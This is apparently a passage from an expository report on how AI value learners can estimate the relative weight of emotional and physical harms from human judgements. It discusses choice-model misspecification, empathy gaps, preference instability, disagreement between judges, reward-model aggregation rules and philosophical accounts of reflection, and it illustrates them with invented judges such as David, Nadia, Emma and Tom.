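Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every other explanation must also contain. A realistic account of human error needs much more. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length that fits the same behaviour. For example, a judge who wants less suffering and usually chooses well behaves just like one who wants more suffering and usually chooses badly.

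Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, provided the programming language is reasonable. They give only informal arguments that a realistic explanation is much more complex, and they label this claim a conjecture. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about values or rationality that nobody can derive from behaviour. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. But views about what is rational differ between cultures, and what people say they value can change with the order of the questions.

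For harm weights, the designer can rule out all three absurd explanations by assuming that judges would rather people suffered less, an assumption few people would dispute. But Clara and David both satisfy it, so the designer still can't tell them apart.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found the same difficulty with people who learn from experience. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success, and an AI system sees the choices but not the results. Suppose the user notices only half of their successes. An option that succeeds 80% of the time looks to them like one that succeeds 40% of the time, so they choose exactly as an accurate user would if every option succeeded half as often. Biechy and colleagues prove that, in such a case, no method based only on the choices is guaranteed to tell the two users apart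 better than a coin toss would.

They then let the system intervene by making one option fail many times in a row. An accurate user eventually abandons it. A user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what they already believe, may keep choosing it, which exposes the bias. But the test can't distinguish an accurate user from one who misses half of their successes and sees every failure, because both react to the failures in the same way. If David underrates distress regardless of what he expects, his error is closer to this second kind. To detect it, a designer would have to change how much of the distress he registers, for instance by having him read a diary of Ben's worst weeks before he answers.

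### How much a wrong choice model matters

A designer has to assume something about how people turn values into answers, so it matters how much damage a wrong assumption can do. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this mathematically, measuring the distance between inferred and true values on a scale from 0, where both rank all courses of action in the same order, to 1, where the two orders are opposite. If the model is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. For a broad class of choice models, including the usual ones for noisy choices, tiny inaccuracies in the observed behaviour can leave the inferred values almost opposite to the true ones.

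These are worst cases, and not all of them can occur in a survey. The result about discounting requires that people's actions affect what happens next, as when a patient puts off an appointment, but a judge who compares Anna with Ben changes nothing for either of them. The result about tiny inaccuracies depends on people with almost no preference. Someone who very slightly prefers A behaves much like someone who very slightly prefers B, but the measure leaves out the strength of preferences, so it counts them as opposites. Mistaking one for the other would usually do little harm.

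Skalse and Abate also point out that if the standard noisy-choice model is wrong only about how noisy people are, the inferred values still rank everything correctly. But the exchange rate between harms can still be wrong. Suppose the judges are more consistent than the designer assumes and their answers follow n² / (n² + 9), which gives an exchange rate of three months. If the designer asks only about one month, 10% will call the distress worse, and fitting n / (n + r) to that figure gives r = 9, or nine months. The designer would be right that the wrist is worse than one month of distress, but the exchange rate would be three times too high. Asking about durations both shorter and longer than three months prevents this.

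Hong and Bhatia (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They agree that someone could construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred values grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of human behaviour, so better psychology would produce better estimates. Skalse and Abate reply that the proof requires a single set of values to fit the data best, which is rarely true, and that many of the results also require a technical condition that nobody has shown to be typical.

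The type of error a designer assumes people make seems to matter more than the size of their errors. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward without knowing about another further away. A model that assumed noisy but far-sighted choices inferred that the nearby reward couldn't be much worse than the distant one. The same kind of model would take a judge who imagines only the first few weeks of Ben's distress for someone who doesn't care about the rest.

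Other researchers build specific errors into the choice model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred preferences while allowing for false beliefs and for plans that people abandon when a temptation gets close. They found that participants explained other people's choices in terms of similar errors. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses the same strategy to estimate what people fail to notice. These methods avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result because they add assumptions about psychology that don't come from the behaviour. In the wrist example, the assumption would have to be about q, so a designer needs evidence of how people misjudge distress.

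### Errors about emotional pain

People seem to underrate emotional pain when they are not feeling it. In *Empathy Gaps for Social Pain* (2011), Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald made some participants feel socially excluded and asked them and others how severe social pain is. In four experiments, participants who had not been made to feel excluded gave lower estimates of both other people's pain and their own past pain. In a fifth study, teachers who were experiencing social pain thought emotional bullying hurt more than other teachers did, and they recommended more help for the victims and harsher punishment for the bullies.

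If most judges are calm when they answer a survey, these results suggest that q is below 1. But the two groups could also differ because people who have just felt excluded exaggerate. The experiments also used brief exclusion rather than months of severe distress, so they don't provide a reliable value of q for Ben's case.

People may remember social pain more vividly than physical pain. In *When Hurt Will Not Heal* (2008), Chen, Williams and colleagues asked people to relive a painful event. Participants reported more pain and did worse on demanding mental tasks after reliving a social injury, such as a betrayal, than after reliving a physical one. *Culture Shapes Empathic Responses to Physical and Social Pain* uses the same contrast to argue that findings about empathy for physical pain may not hold for social pain. A judge who has had both a fracture and a humiliation may therefore remember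 the humiliation much more vividly, and so equate a broken wrist with fewer months of distress than they otherwise would.

People may judge a humiliation to be worse than a fracture because the humiliation still hurts to remember, and this is only partly an error. If it hurts again each time someone remembers it, that later pain is part of how severe the harm is, and a judge is right to count it. The mistake would be to forget how much the fracture hurt at the time.

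People often overestimate the strength of their own future feelings, the opposite of the error Nordgren and colleagues' participants made. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues found that people overestimated how unhappy they would be some time after setbacks such as a romantic break-up or being denied a permanent university post. They argued that people overlook how well they cope. Levine, Lench and colleagues disputed the size of this effect in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012). Part of the apparent error arose because researchers had often asked people how they would feel about an event but later asked how they felt in general. Wilson and Gilbert have defended the original finding.

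A designer therefore can't correct all judgements of emotional harm by the same factor. Judges asked about Ben are told how long his distress lasts, so they have little room to overestimate that, but they may still underestimate its intensity. Judges asked about "losing a job" have to estimate the duration themselves, so they could overestimate the duration and underestimate the intensity. These errors could partly cancel, or the overestimate could be larger.

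### When a low weight might not be an error

Someone might also give fear little weight because they don't care about it. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* describes a group for whom it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Cardinale and Marsh wrote four versions of each of eight stories. In one story, a stranger in a park laughs at you and you throw a large rock at him. The rock either knocks him unconscious or just misses, and he either sees it coming or never notices, so the four versions cause injury, fear, both or neither. Participants rated how acceptable the act was, and then how frightened and harmed the victim was.

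The researchers ran the experiment with 39 people and again with 51, and divided each group at its median score on a psychopathy questionnaire. The lower-scoring half judged it worse to frighten the stranger than to throw a rock he never noticed. The higher-scoring half did not reliably distinguish between these two acts, although they condemned injuring him. Yet the researchers found no difference in how frightened the two halves thought the victims were. On a 7-point scale, the group of 39 rated victims' fear at an average of 5.31 when the act caused only fear, and 2.17 when it caused neither fear nor injury.

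One explanation is that the upper half recognised the fear but did not mind causing it, which would be a difference in values. Cardinale and Marsh prefer the explanation that these people fail to understand fear as a bad experience in its own right, which would be an error about what fear is like for the victim. In an earlier study of 40 people, the same researchers found that participants with higher scores were less likely to say that a threat such as "You better watch your back" would frighten them (r = −.38). They also quote a sex offender who told an interviewer that he had been frightened himself and "it wasn't unpleasant". If that was true, his mistake was to assume that his victims felt the same.

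The fear ratings are inconclusive, because someone can recognise that a victim is very frightened without grasping how bad that is. The scenarios also made the fear so obvious that, as the researchers acknowledge, they probably couldn't reveal differences in how well people recognise it.

The evidence for a difference between the high-scoring and low-scoring halves is also weak. The difference was significant in the first experiment (p = .027) but narrowly missed significance in the second (p = .052). After the researchers corrected for high scorers being more lenient about everything, they found no steady relationship between psychopathy scores and judgements about causing fear, so the effect depends on splitting the sample in two. The upper half were mostly students with above-median scores, not people with a diagnosis.

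A designer could learn more from people who give a victim's fear little weight by asking how bad the fear is for the victim instead of how acceptable the act is. The designer could then show them how victims describe the fear and ask whether they stand by their answer. Some may say they hadn't realised how bad it was, which means they had made an error, but those who believe the description and still give fear almost no weight have different values. The designer might object to those values, but would be wrong to record them as a mistake.

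### Answers that change from one session to the next

Some errors are easier to detect because people don't make them every time. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a different order so that people would be less likely to recognise the questions.

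The larger of the two studies analysed 52 people. When one patient had a clear advantage, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three controversial questions, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. All but 5 people changed their answer to at least one repeated question. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will contradict themselves in about 24% of pairs of answers to the same question (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

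Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people gave different answers to the same question. They took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones (13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one question, for example). A message also asked them to confirm each choice, which let them correct slips, but they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Their answers were least stable when their other choices implied that they saw the two patients as almost equal (r = .43 between stability and the size of the difference).

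People answer least consistently on close calls, which are also the most informative questions for estimating harm weights. This makes estimation harder, but it needn't bias the result, because under the choice model, a judge who considers two harms equally bad picks each of them half the time.

People might also change the way they decide. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the predictions. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. The researchers also simulated a decision-maker who applied one fixed rule perfectly. Models of that simulated person from different sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule exactly. Fitting error could therefore account for over half of the apparent change within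 a person.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question's difficulty. Models from different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which would be surprising if the only variation in people's answers were a constant amount of noise. Some participants came to rely on fewer characteristics of the patients, while others seemed to vary at random.

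To separate noise from change, a designer can repeat a question both within a session and between sessions, as Keswani and colleagues did. Suppose a judge calls four months of distress worse than the wrist with probability p₁ in the first session and p₂ in the second. Two answers from the same session differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and answers from different sessions differ with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average of the two within-session figures leaves

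extra disagreement between sessions = (p₁ − p₂)²

If the judge is noisy but hasn't changed, they will contradict themselves as often within a session as between sessions. Suppose instead that their exchange rate falls from 12 months to 1⅓ months. The probability that they call four months of distress worse then rises from 25% to 75%, so they will contradict themselves 37.5% of the time within a session and 62.5% of the time between sessions.

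Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the exchange rate falls from six months to three, the probability rises from 40% to 57%, which adds only 3 percentage points of disagreement. A designer would notice if everyone's rate halved, because the group's estimate would halve too. But if some judges' rates doubled while others' halved, the average could stay the same, and finding the change would take many repeated answers from many judges. Judges who remember their earlier answers will also look too consistent within a session, so some of the noise between sessions will look like change.

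Even a real change may come from someone's mood rather than their values. A person who feels low may give distress more weight in every answer that session. With three or more sessions, a designer can check whether the weight returns to its earlier level, as it should after a bad day, or keeps moving in one direction. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone don't show why people change. A judge who starts to ignore the wrist's healing time may have decided that it doesn't matter, or may be bored with the survey.

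Discarding the most inconsistent judges can bias the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing them reversed the majority's judgement about harm for nearly one prompt in five, and their inconsistency leaned in one direction instead of averaging out. It is safer to estimate each judge's noise and give noisy answers less influence. But even a consistent judge can be inaccurate. David could give the same answers every week for a year and still register only half of Ben's distress.

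### Evidence that separates errors from values

A designer can ask people about a harm while they are experiencing it or soon afterwards. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) similarly argues that a person who rates a language model's answer immediately may not yet know its consequences. For the wrist example, the designer could recruit people during a period of severe distress, ask how it compares with a broken wrist, and ask again six months after they recover. Answers from people who have also had a fracture would be especially useful.

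People who have experienced severe distress can also misjudge it. Someone still in distress may be unable to imagine it ending, and someone who has recovered may have forgotten how bad it was. If both groups answer about 1.5 months and people without the experience answer 3, the latter group is probably underrating distress. If answers given during and after the distress differ widely, at least one is wrong, but the designer doesn't know which.

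Judges can also correct themselves. The designer could show David an account of months like Ben's, let him answer again, and ask whether his first answer was a mistake. Asking him matters because a vivid story can change an answer without improving it. To check for this, the designer could give another group an equally vivid account of a broken wrist. If each story increases the weight of the harm it describes, the judges may be responding to vividness more than to information. The confirmation message in Boerstler and colleagues' study gave participants no new information, which may be why so few changed their answers.

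A third option is to measure the bias in a task where the designer already knows what people want or what the right answer is. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses methods that learn how people behave when their rewards are known, then use that knowledge to infer rewards that are unknown. Economists use the same idea to study beliefs. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers could infer what professional tennis players believed about their serves because they could assume the players wanted to win.

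For distress, judges could read descriptions of real people and predict something countable, such as how many nights a month each person lay awake in fear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they predict an average of 6 nights and the people recorded an average of 12. If judges miss the same share of the distress as of the sleepless nights, q is 6/12 = 0.5, and the exchange rate falls from 3 months to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A count is better than a rating out of 10, because two people may use the same rating for different amounts of distress. Sikström and colleagues found that readers rated psychological violence about a point lower than victims did, but this problem with ratings is one reason why q can't be calculated directly from that difference.

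The correction adds uncertainty. In the earlier calculation with 300 answers, the natural logarithm of the exchange rate had a standard error of 0.126. If the logarithm of q has a standard error of 0.2, the combined standard error is √(0.126² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.24, and the 95% interval around 1.5 months runs from about 0.9 to 2.4 months. Doubling the number of answers to 600 would narrow the interval only to about 1.0 to 2.3 months. The designer would gain more by measuring q better and by checking whether judges who underestimate the number of sleepless nights also underestimate how bad those nights are.

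## Handling disagreement between judges

Judges can see a harm clearly and still disagree about how bad it is. In an invented version of the wrist example, half the judges think the broken wrist is as bad as 3 months of severe distress, and the other half think it is as bad as 12 months. The judges are fairly consistent, so the chance that a judge calls n months of distress worse than the broken wrist is n² / (n² + 9) in the first half and n² / (n² + 144) in the second. For comparison, the last column of the table shows judges who are just as consistent but all think the wrist is as bad as 6 months of distress.

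| Months of distress | Rate of 3 months (%) | Rate of 12 months (%) | Both halves pooled (%) | Everyone at 6 months (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 50 | 6 | 28 | 20 |
| 6 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 12 | 94 | 50 | 72 | 80 |
| 24 | 98 | 80 | 89 | 94 |

The pooled answers cross 50% at six months, although no judge has that exchange rate. The mixture shows only in the pooled curve being flatter than the curve in the last column. Careless judges would flatten it too, so the designer should ask each judge some questions twice to tell the two causes apart. At six months, two answers from the same judge would match 68% of the time in the mixed group, while answers from two different judges would match 50% of the time. If everyone had a rate of six months, both figures would be 50%.

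The flattening is much harder to see when judges are noisier. If half of them follow n / (n + 3) and half follow n / (n + 12), the pooled curve stays within about two percentage points of the six-month curve. The designer would then need many answers from each judge to find the split. The split matters because, when the distress lasts between 3 and 12 months, half the judges will think the system has chosen the worse harm, whatever rate it uses.

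### How much people disagree about harm

For *PLURIHARMS* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 US adults rate the same 150 requests to an AI system. Participants imagined that the system answered each request helpfully and accurately, then rated the potential harm from 0 to 100. Asking about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and asking how to traffic children across borders marked the top. A language model wrote the requests, and the researchers chose many borderline ones, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm cases.

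Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings. People gave higher ratings to requests involving imminent and tangible dangers, such as self-harm, crime or harm to children. With the other features held constant, they gave lower ratings to requests involving psychological or social harm. A system trained to match these ratings would therefore tend to be less careful about emotional harm.

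This does not prove that people give emotional harm a low weight. A rating of a request combines how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how bad it would be for each person. People may have thought a request involving psychological harm was unlikely to hurt anyone much. In addition, a language model, not a person, decided which requests involved psychological harm. And much of the harm in child abuse or self-harm is emotional, so the statistical model may have attributed some of the concern about emotional harm to those categories.

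Participants' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Traits also changed how people responded to particular harms. For example, psychological harm lowered the ratings given by older participants very slightly more than those given by younger ones.

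GPT-4.1 predicted a participant's ratings more accurately from their own other ratings than from the group's averages. Given 100 of a participant's ratings, its predictions for the other 50 requests were wrong by about 20 points on average, which is still a large error. Given the group's average ratings instead, it was wrong by about 25 points. Li and colleagues suggest that personalised methods learn how each person weighs different features of harm, but some of the improvement could come from learning whether someone gives high ratings to everything.

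### Disagreement about who is easily hurt

Two judges may disagree about an act because they expect it to do different amounts of harm. In *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues argue that such differences explain much of the moral disagreement between American liberals and conservatives. In their view, both sides want to protect the vulnerable but make different assumptions about who is vulnerable.

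Researchers asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various targets are to harm, mistreatment and victimisation. In one study of 932 people, more conservative participants gave lower ratings to undocumented immigrants, Muslims and transgender people (r = −.47) and higher ratings to state troopers, corporate leaders and other authorities (r = .29). In another, with 381 people and 20 targets, participants thought it more immoral to hurt the targets they considered more vulnerable. The strength of this relationship did not differ significantly between liberals and conservatives.

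Disagreements between judges are partly about facts. Two invented judges, Emma and Tom, both think a broken wrist is as bad as three months of severe distress. The designer asks them whether a police officer would suffer more from a broken wrist or from a week of public abuse. Emma says the abuse is worse because she expects it to cause four months of severe distress. Tom expects only one month, so he says the wrist is worse. A choice model fitted to these answers would give Emma and Tom different harm weights, even though they weigh the harms the same way.

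Research could measure how long police officers stay distressed after such abuse, which would be better than averaging Emma's and Tom's guesses. The designer can separate the two questions by first asking judges how long they expect the distress to last, then asking them to compare distress of a stated duration with the wrist injury. The system can then use the research to predict the officer's distress and the judges' comparisons to weigh it against the injury.

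However, beliefs about vulnerability explain only part of the disagreement. When 400 people judged six controversial acts, such as detaining immigrants or burning the American flag, conservatism still predicted their judgements after the researchers controlled for these beliefs, though the relationship weakened by a little over a third. The vulnerability ratings may also express values. Conservatives rated the Bible and the flag as more vulnerable than liberals did, and it is hard to think of a measurement that would show who was right.

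Womick and colleagues also tested whether changing these beliefs changes moral judgements. In their story, a chief executive hurries past a homeless man who asks her for money. Participants who first wrote about how she could be vulnerable judged her less harshly than those who wrote nothing (3.85 and 4.34 on a 7-point scale). But the story takes place at a garage entrance near dark, so the writing task may simply have led people to think she was afraid to stop. The studies also didn't measure beliefs about emotional and physical vulnerability separately, so they don't show whether people disagree more about one than the other.

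### What a reward model learns from mixed judgements

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and train a reward model that has no information about who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information "hidden context". It proves that, with enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule based on each option's average share of wins against the others.

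The rule ignores how strongly people feel. In the paper's example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority and may leave poorer students not knowing how to pay for college. If the only options are to mention the grant or leave it out, and 80% of users prefer to leave it out, that option scores ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 points higher. The gap would be the same whether the omission mildly annoyed the other 20% or forced them to give up college.

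Borda count can also contradict the majority. In another invented version of the wrist example, 60% of judges have an exchange rate of 12 months, 40% have a rate of 3 months, and nobody makes mistakes. The judges compare the broken wrist, six months of distress and five months of distress.

| Harm | Judged worse than the wrist (%) | Judged worse than six months (%) | Judged worse than five months (%) | Average (%) |
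|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of distress | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| Broken wrist | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Five months of distress | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

A Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each harm would rank six months of distress as the worst harm. It would predict that 58% of judges call it worse than the wrist injury, when only 40% do. This happens because every judge says six months of distress is worse than five, which raises the score for six months. Without the five-month option, the wrist injury would rank higher. The formula n / (n + r) avoids this error because it ties the badness of five months to that of six, but a reward model can score every answer separately and so can make the same error.

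Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover people's average evaluation from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The ranking matches the average if people's disagreement follows the same pattern for every option. That condition may well fail for harms, because judges are likely to disagree more about months of fear than about a broken wrist. Borda count also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. A judge who wants distress to count for more could claim that one day of it is worse than a broken wrist.

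As an alternative, the researchers propose learning a distribution of scores for each option. One version estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and rises towards 1. If people disagree widely about an option, σ is large and the predicted probability moves closer to 0.5. Another version estimates the probability of each of several possible scores, so it could in principle show two peaks where a normal distribution would show one wide one.

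They tested both versions on a dataset in which some people had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than from disagreement about the same answer. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined, so the method had detected the hidden conflict.

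The distributions also help avoid answers that some people strongly object to. The researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of its mean, and tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a system give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts, compared with 13% for a model that predicted several possible scores and used the bottom 1%. The second model was slightly less accurate about helpfulness (66.2%, compared with 68.2%). The disagreement in this test came from different instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the method would handle disagreement between people with different values.

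### One set of weights for everyone

A system that sends the same public warning to a whole city has to use one set of weights. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system that must behave the same way towards everyone does best by maximising the average reward across types of user. This takes account of how much each type gains or loses, but developers need some information about who gave which answer. Shirali and colleagues found that even a little of this information helps.

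Averaging also requires a common scale, and exchange rates don't provide one. If half the judges think the wrist injury is as bad as 3 months of distress and the rest think it is as bad as 12, the average depends on which harm has a fixed weight. If the injury has a weight of 1, a month of distress has a weight of 1/3 or 1/12. The mean is 5/24, which makes the injury as bad as 4.8 months. If a month of distress has a weight of 1 instead, the injury has a weight of 3 or 12, and the mean is 7.5 months. Averaging the logarithms gives 6 months in either case, so it is the safest choice for a designer who needs a single number, but it doesn't show whether a month of distress is as bad for one judge as for another.

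Averaging people's weights can serve minorities badly. Suppose, in an extreme, invented case, that 70% of people care only about physical harm and 30% care only about emotional harm, so the average weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The system must repeatedly choose between preventing x units of physical harm and y units of emotional harm, with both amounts drawn at random from the same range. It prevents the emotional harm only if 0.3y > 0.7x, which happens in about 21% of cases, less than the minority's 30% share of the population.

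Feffer and Heidari (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found the same pattern in a proposal to average people's preferences about self-driving cars. The minority won a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and the gap grew as the two groups' views moved apart. If people misreported their preferences strategically, the majority won every dispute in any stable equilibrium of fixed strategies.

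Voting doesn't require a common scale. If judges vote between possible exchange rates and each prefers the one closest to their own, the median rate wins. A judge whose rate is 12 months can't raise the median by claiming it is 100, so lying is less useful than with an average. But the median doesn't depend on how far away the losing side is. If 51% of judges have a rate of 3 months and 49% have a rate of 12, the median is 3, and it jumps to 12 if a few people change their minds. Feffer and Heidari also discuss choosing one person at random and following their preferences. That would give a minority its proportional share of decisions, but two patients with the same symptoms could get different advice by chance.

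Other rules give more protection to whoever would do worst. According to *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), most attempts to combine values in AI use a sum or a majority vote, but researchers have also tried a Nash product, which multiplies people's benefits, and a Rawlsian rule, which maximises the benefit to the worst-off person. Suppose one policy gives two equally large groups benefits of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The sum favours the unequal policy (10 against 8), while the product (16 against 9) and the Rawlsian rule (4 against 1) favour the equal one. A Rawlsian designer would accept a large loss to one group to prevent a slightly larger loss to another. The sum and the Rawlsian rule also require measuring both groups' benefits on a common scale, but the product does not, because doubling all of one group's numbers doubles the product for every policy and leaves the ranking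 unchanged.

### Separate weights for groups and individuals

Using separate weights for different groups avoids imposing a compromise that nobody holds. The groups could be countries, since McKee and colleagues found that ratings of emotional harm differed between the six countries they studied. But demographic groups are often a poor guide to individuals' judgements. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, used a language model to write a short description of each person's values from their past judgements, then grouped people with similar descriptions. These groups predicted judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups.

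A designer could therefore group judges by their answers and give the 3-month and 12-month judges separate weights. The system would still have to work out which group a new user belongs to, and an error could harm someone near the boundary. People may also object when a system treats them as members of a group they didn't choose.

Separate weights for each user make the most sense when the user alone bears the consequences. One user who asks about a mole may prefer several weeks of fear to a small risk of untreated cancer, while another may prefer the risk. Each could reasonably expect an answer that reflects their own priorities. But a dozen comparisons give only a very uncertain estimate of how one person weighs emotional harm against physical harm, so the system would need a hierarchical model that combines the user's answers with other people's. It would also have to store sensitive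 information about what the user fears.

The argument for using each user's own weights fails when other people bear the harm. A manager who gives no weight to humiliation might ask for help writing a harsh message to an employee. A system that used the manager's weights would ignore humiliation, the main harm the message could do. Better predictions of the manager's judgement, like those in the study by Li and colleagues, would make the system more responsive to the manager without giving the employee any say.

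### A range of weights and the people who suffer most

The designer can also keep the whole range of exchange rates. If judges' rates run from 3 to 12 months, they all agree that the wrist injury is worse than two months of distress and that 15 months of distress is worse than the wrist injury. The system can act on these judgements without favouring any judge. For durations between 3 and 12 months, it could ask the person affected or follow a published default. Keeping the range makes the disagreement visible, but a few extreme judges can widen it so much that they all agree on almost no comparisons. Using only the middle 90% of rates would help, though it might exclude the people who know the harm best.

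The system also cannot resolve the contested cases just by being cautious. Suppose it has to choose between six months of distress and a broken wrist. If harm is measured in broken wrists, the distress could be as bad as 0.5 or 2 of them, so avoiding the worst possibility means choosing the broken wrist. If harm is measured in months of distress, the broken wrist could be as bad as 3 or 12 months, so the same rule means choosing the distress. The designer has to decide which error would be worse, because the range of weights does not determine that.

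The people who most often suffer a harm may be a small minority of the judges. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of judges have lived through severe distress and have an exchange rate of 1.5 months, while everyone else has a rate of 3. If both groups follow the ratio model, the pooled answers cross 50% at 2.9 months, so the experienced judges have almost no influence. Recruiting equal numbers from both groups would lower the rate to 2.1 months. The designer should do the same for people who have had serious injuries, or the sample would give too much weight to emotional harm.

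Giving experienced judges more influence is easier to justify when they know something the others don't, such as what months of fear are like, than when everyone agrees about the experience and disagrees only about values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that treating everyone's preferences alike is less appropriate for overall judgements that include legal and moral considerations. It suggests, for example, that copyright holders might have a veto over copying their work, even if the majority would benefit.

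A similar veto could protect people who are especially likely to suffer emotional harm, but it would not work in the mole example. People prone to panic could veto the blunt answer and people at high risk of skin cancer could veto the gentle one, leaving the system with no answer to give. It would be more workable to limit how much harm any one group may bear and require a search for a third wording that both groups can accept. For example, the system could tell users that most such moles are harmless but that a doctor should still look at theirs this week.

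## Testing learned weights against what people would think on reflection

A system could combine its judges' answers fairly and still learn weights that most of the judges would abandon after a week's thought. To check for this, a designer has to compare the learned weights with the weights people would give on reflection, which no one can observe directly. A value learner would look for those weights in quite different ways depending on which philosopher's account of reflection it followed.

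### Three accounts of reflection

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method he called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with their considered judgements, the ones they make when they are calm, feel confident and have nothing to gain. They then look for principles that explain these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise one of them, and they continue until the principles and judgements fit together. A value learner could apply this method to harms. It would ask judges to compare harms and also to give principles (for instance, on whether suffering counts equally whatever causes it). It would then point out any contradictions and let the judges resolve them.

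Suppose an invented judge, Nadia, gives these answers:

- A broken wrist is as bad as three months of severe distress.
- One month of severe distress is as bad as two sprained ankles.
- A broken wrist is as bad as two sprained ankles.

If the wrist equals three months and each month equals two ankles, the wrist should equal six ankles, but Nadia said two. An ordinary choice model would compromise by fitting all her answers as closely as possible. A learner that followed Rawls would show her the contradiction and ask what she wants to change.

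This would not help David, the invented judge who registers only half of Ben's distress, because his answers are already consistent. Other philosophers emphasize knowledge more. Peter Railton argued in the 1980s that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to want. A learner following this account would try to predict how David would answer if he knew exactly what months like Ben's are like and how well a broken wrist heals. It could do this by measuring how judges' answers shift as they learn more, then extrapolating.

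Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, went further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The system would predict how everyone's wishes would develop and act where the predictions agree. If David wishes he were more patient with anxious friends, the system would predict how that more patient David would weigh distress. If the predicted exchange rates for all the judges ran from one to two months, the system could treat three months of distress as worse than the wrist injury, but the judges would still disagree about whether a month and a half was worse.

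The accounts can give different weights for the same person. Reflective equilibrium might leave David at 3 months, because nothing he believes conflicts with that figure. If he were informed, his rate would be 1.5 months, and if he were the person he would like to be, he might settle on 1 month. The accounts also differ in how easily anyone can check their results. Judges can make their own answers consistent in an afternoon and can learn some of the facts, but nobody has completed the process Yudkowsky describes, so a team has nothing to compare its predictions with.

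### Objections to relying on reflection

Reflection may lead to more than one result. If Nadia keeps both of her answers about ankles, her exchange rate falls to one month. If she revises either answer, it stays at three months. She is consistent in every case, so consistency alone gives her no reason to prefer one result. She could appeal to a principle, but reflective equilibrium allows her to revise principles too. Rawls left open whether reflection would lead everyone to the same conclusions.

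Learning the same facts may not lead people to agree on a weight either. Adler and Dolan studied where people's preferences over health and happiness come from, and concluded that information matters much less than who people are. If the same is true of harms, judges who have read the same evidence will still have different exchange rates. That would make it harder to find one reflective weight for everybody, but reflection could still rule out some weights. None of Nadia's repairs takes her to 12 months, so a system that used 12 would be wrong about her whichever repair she chose.

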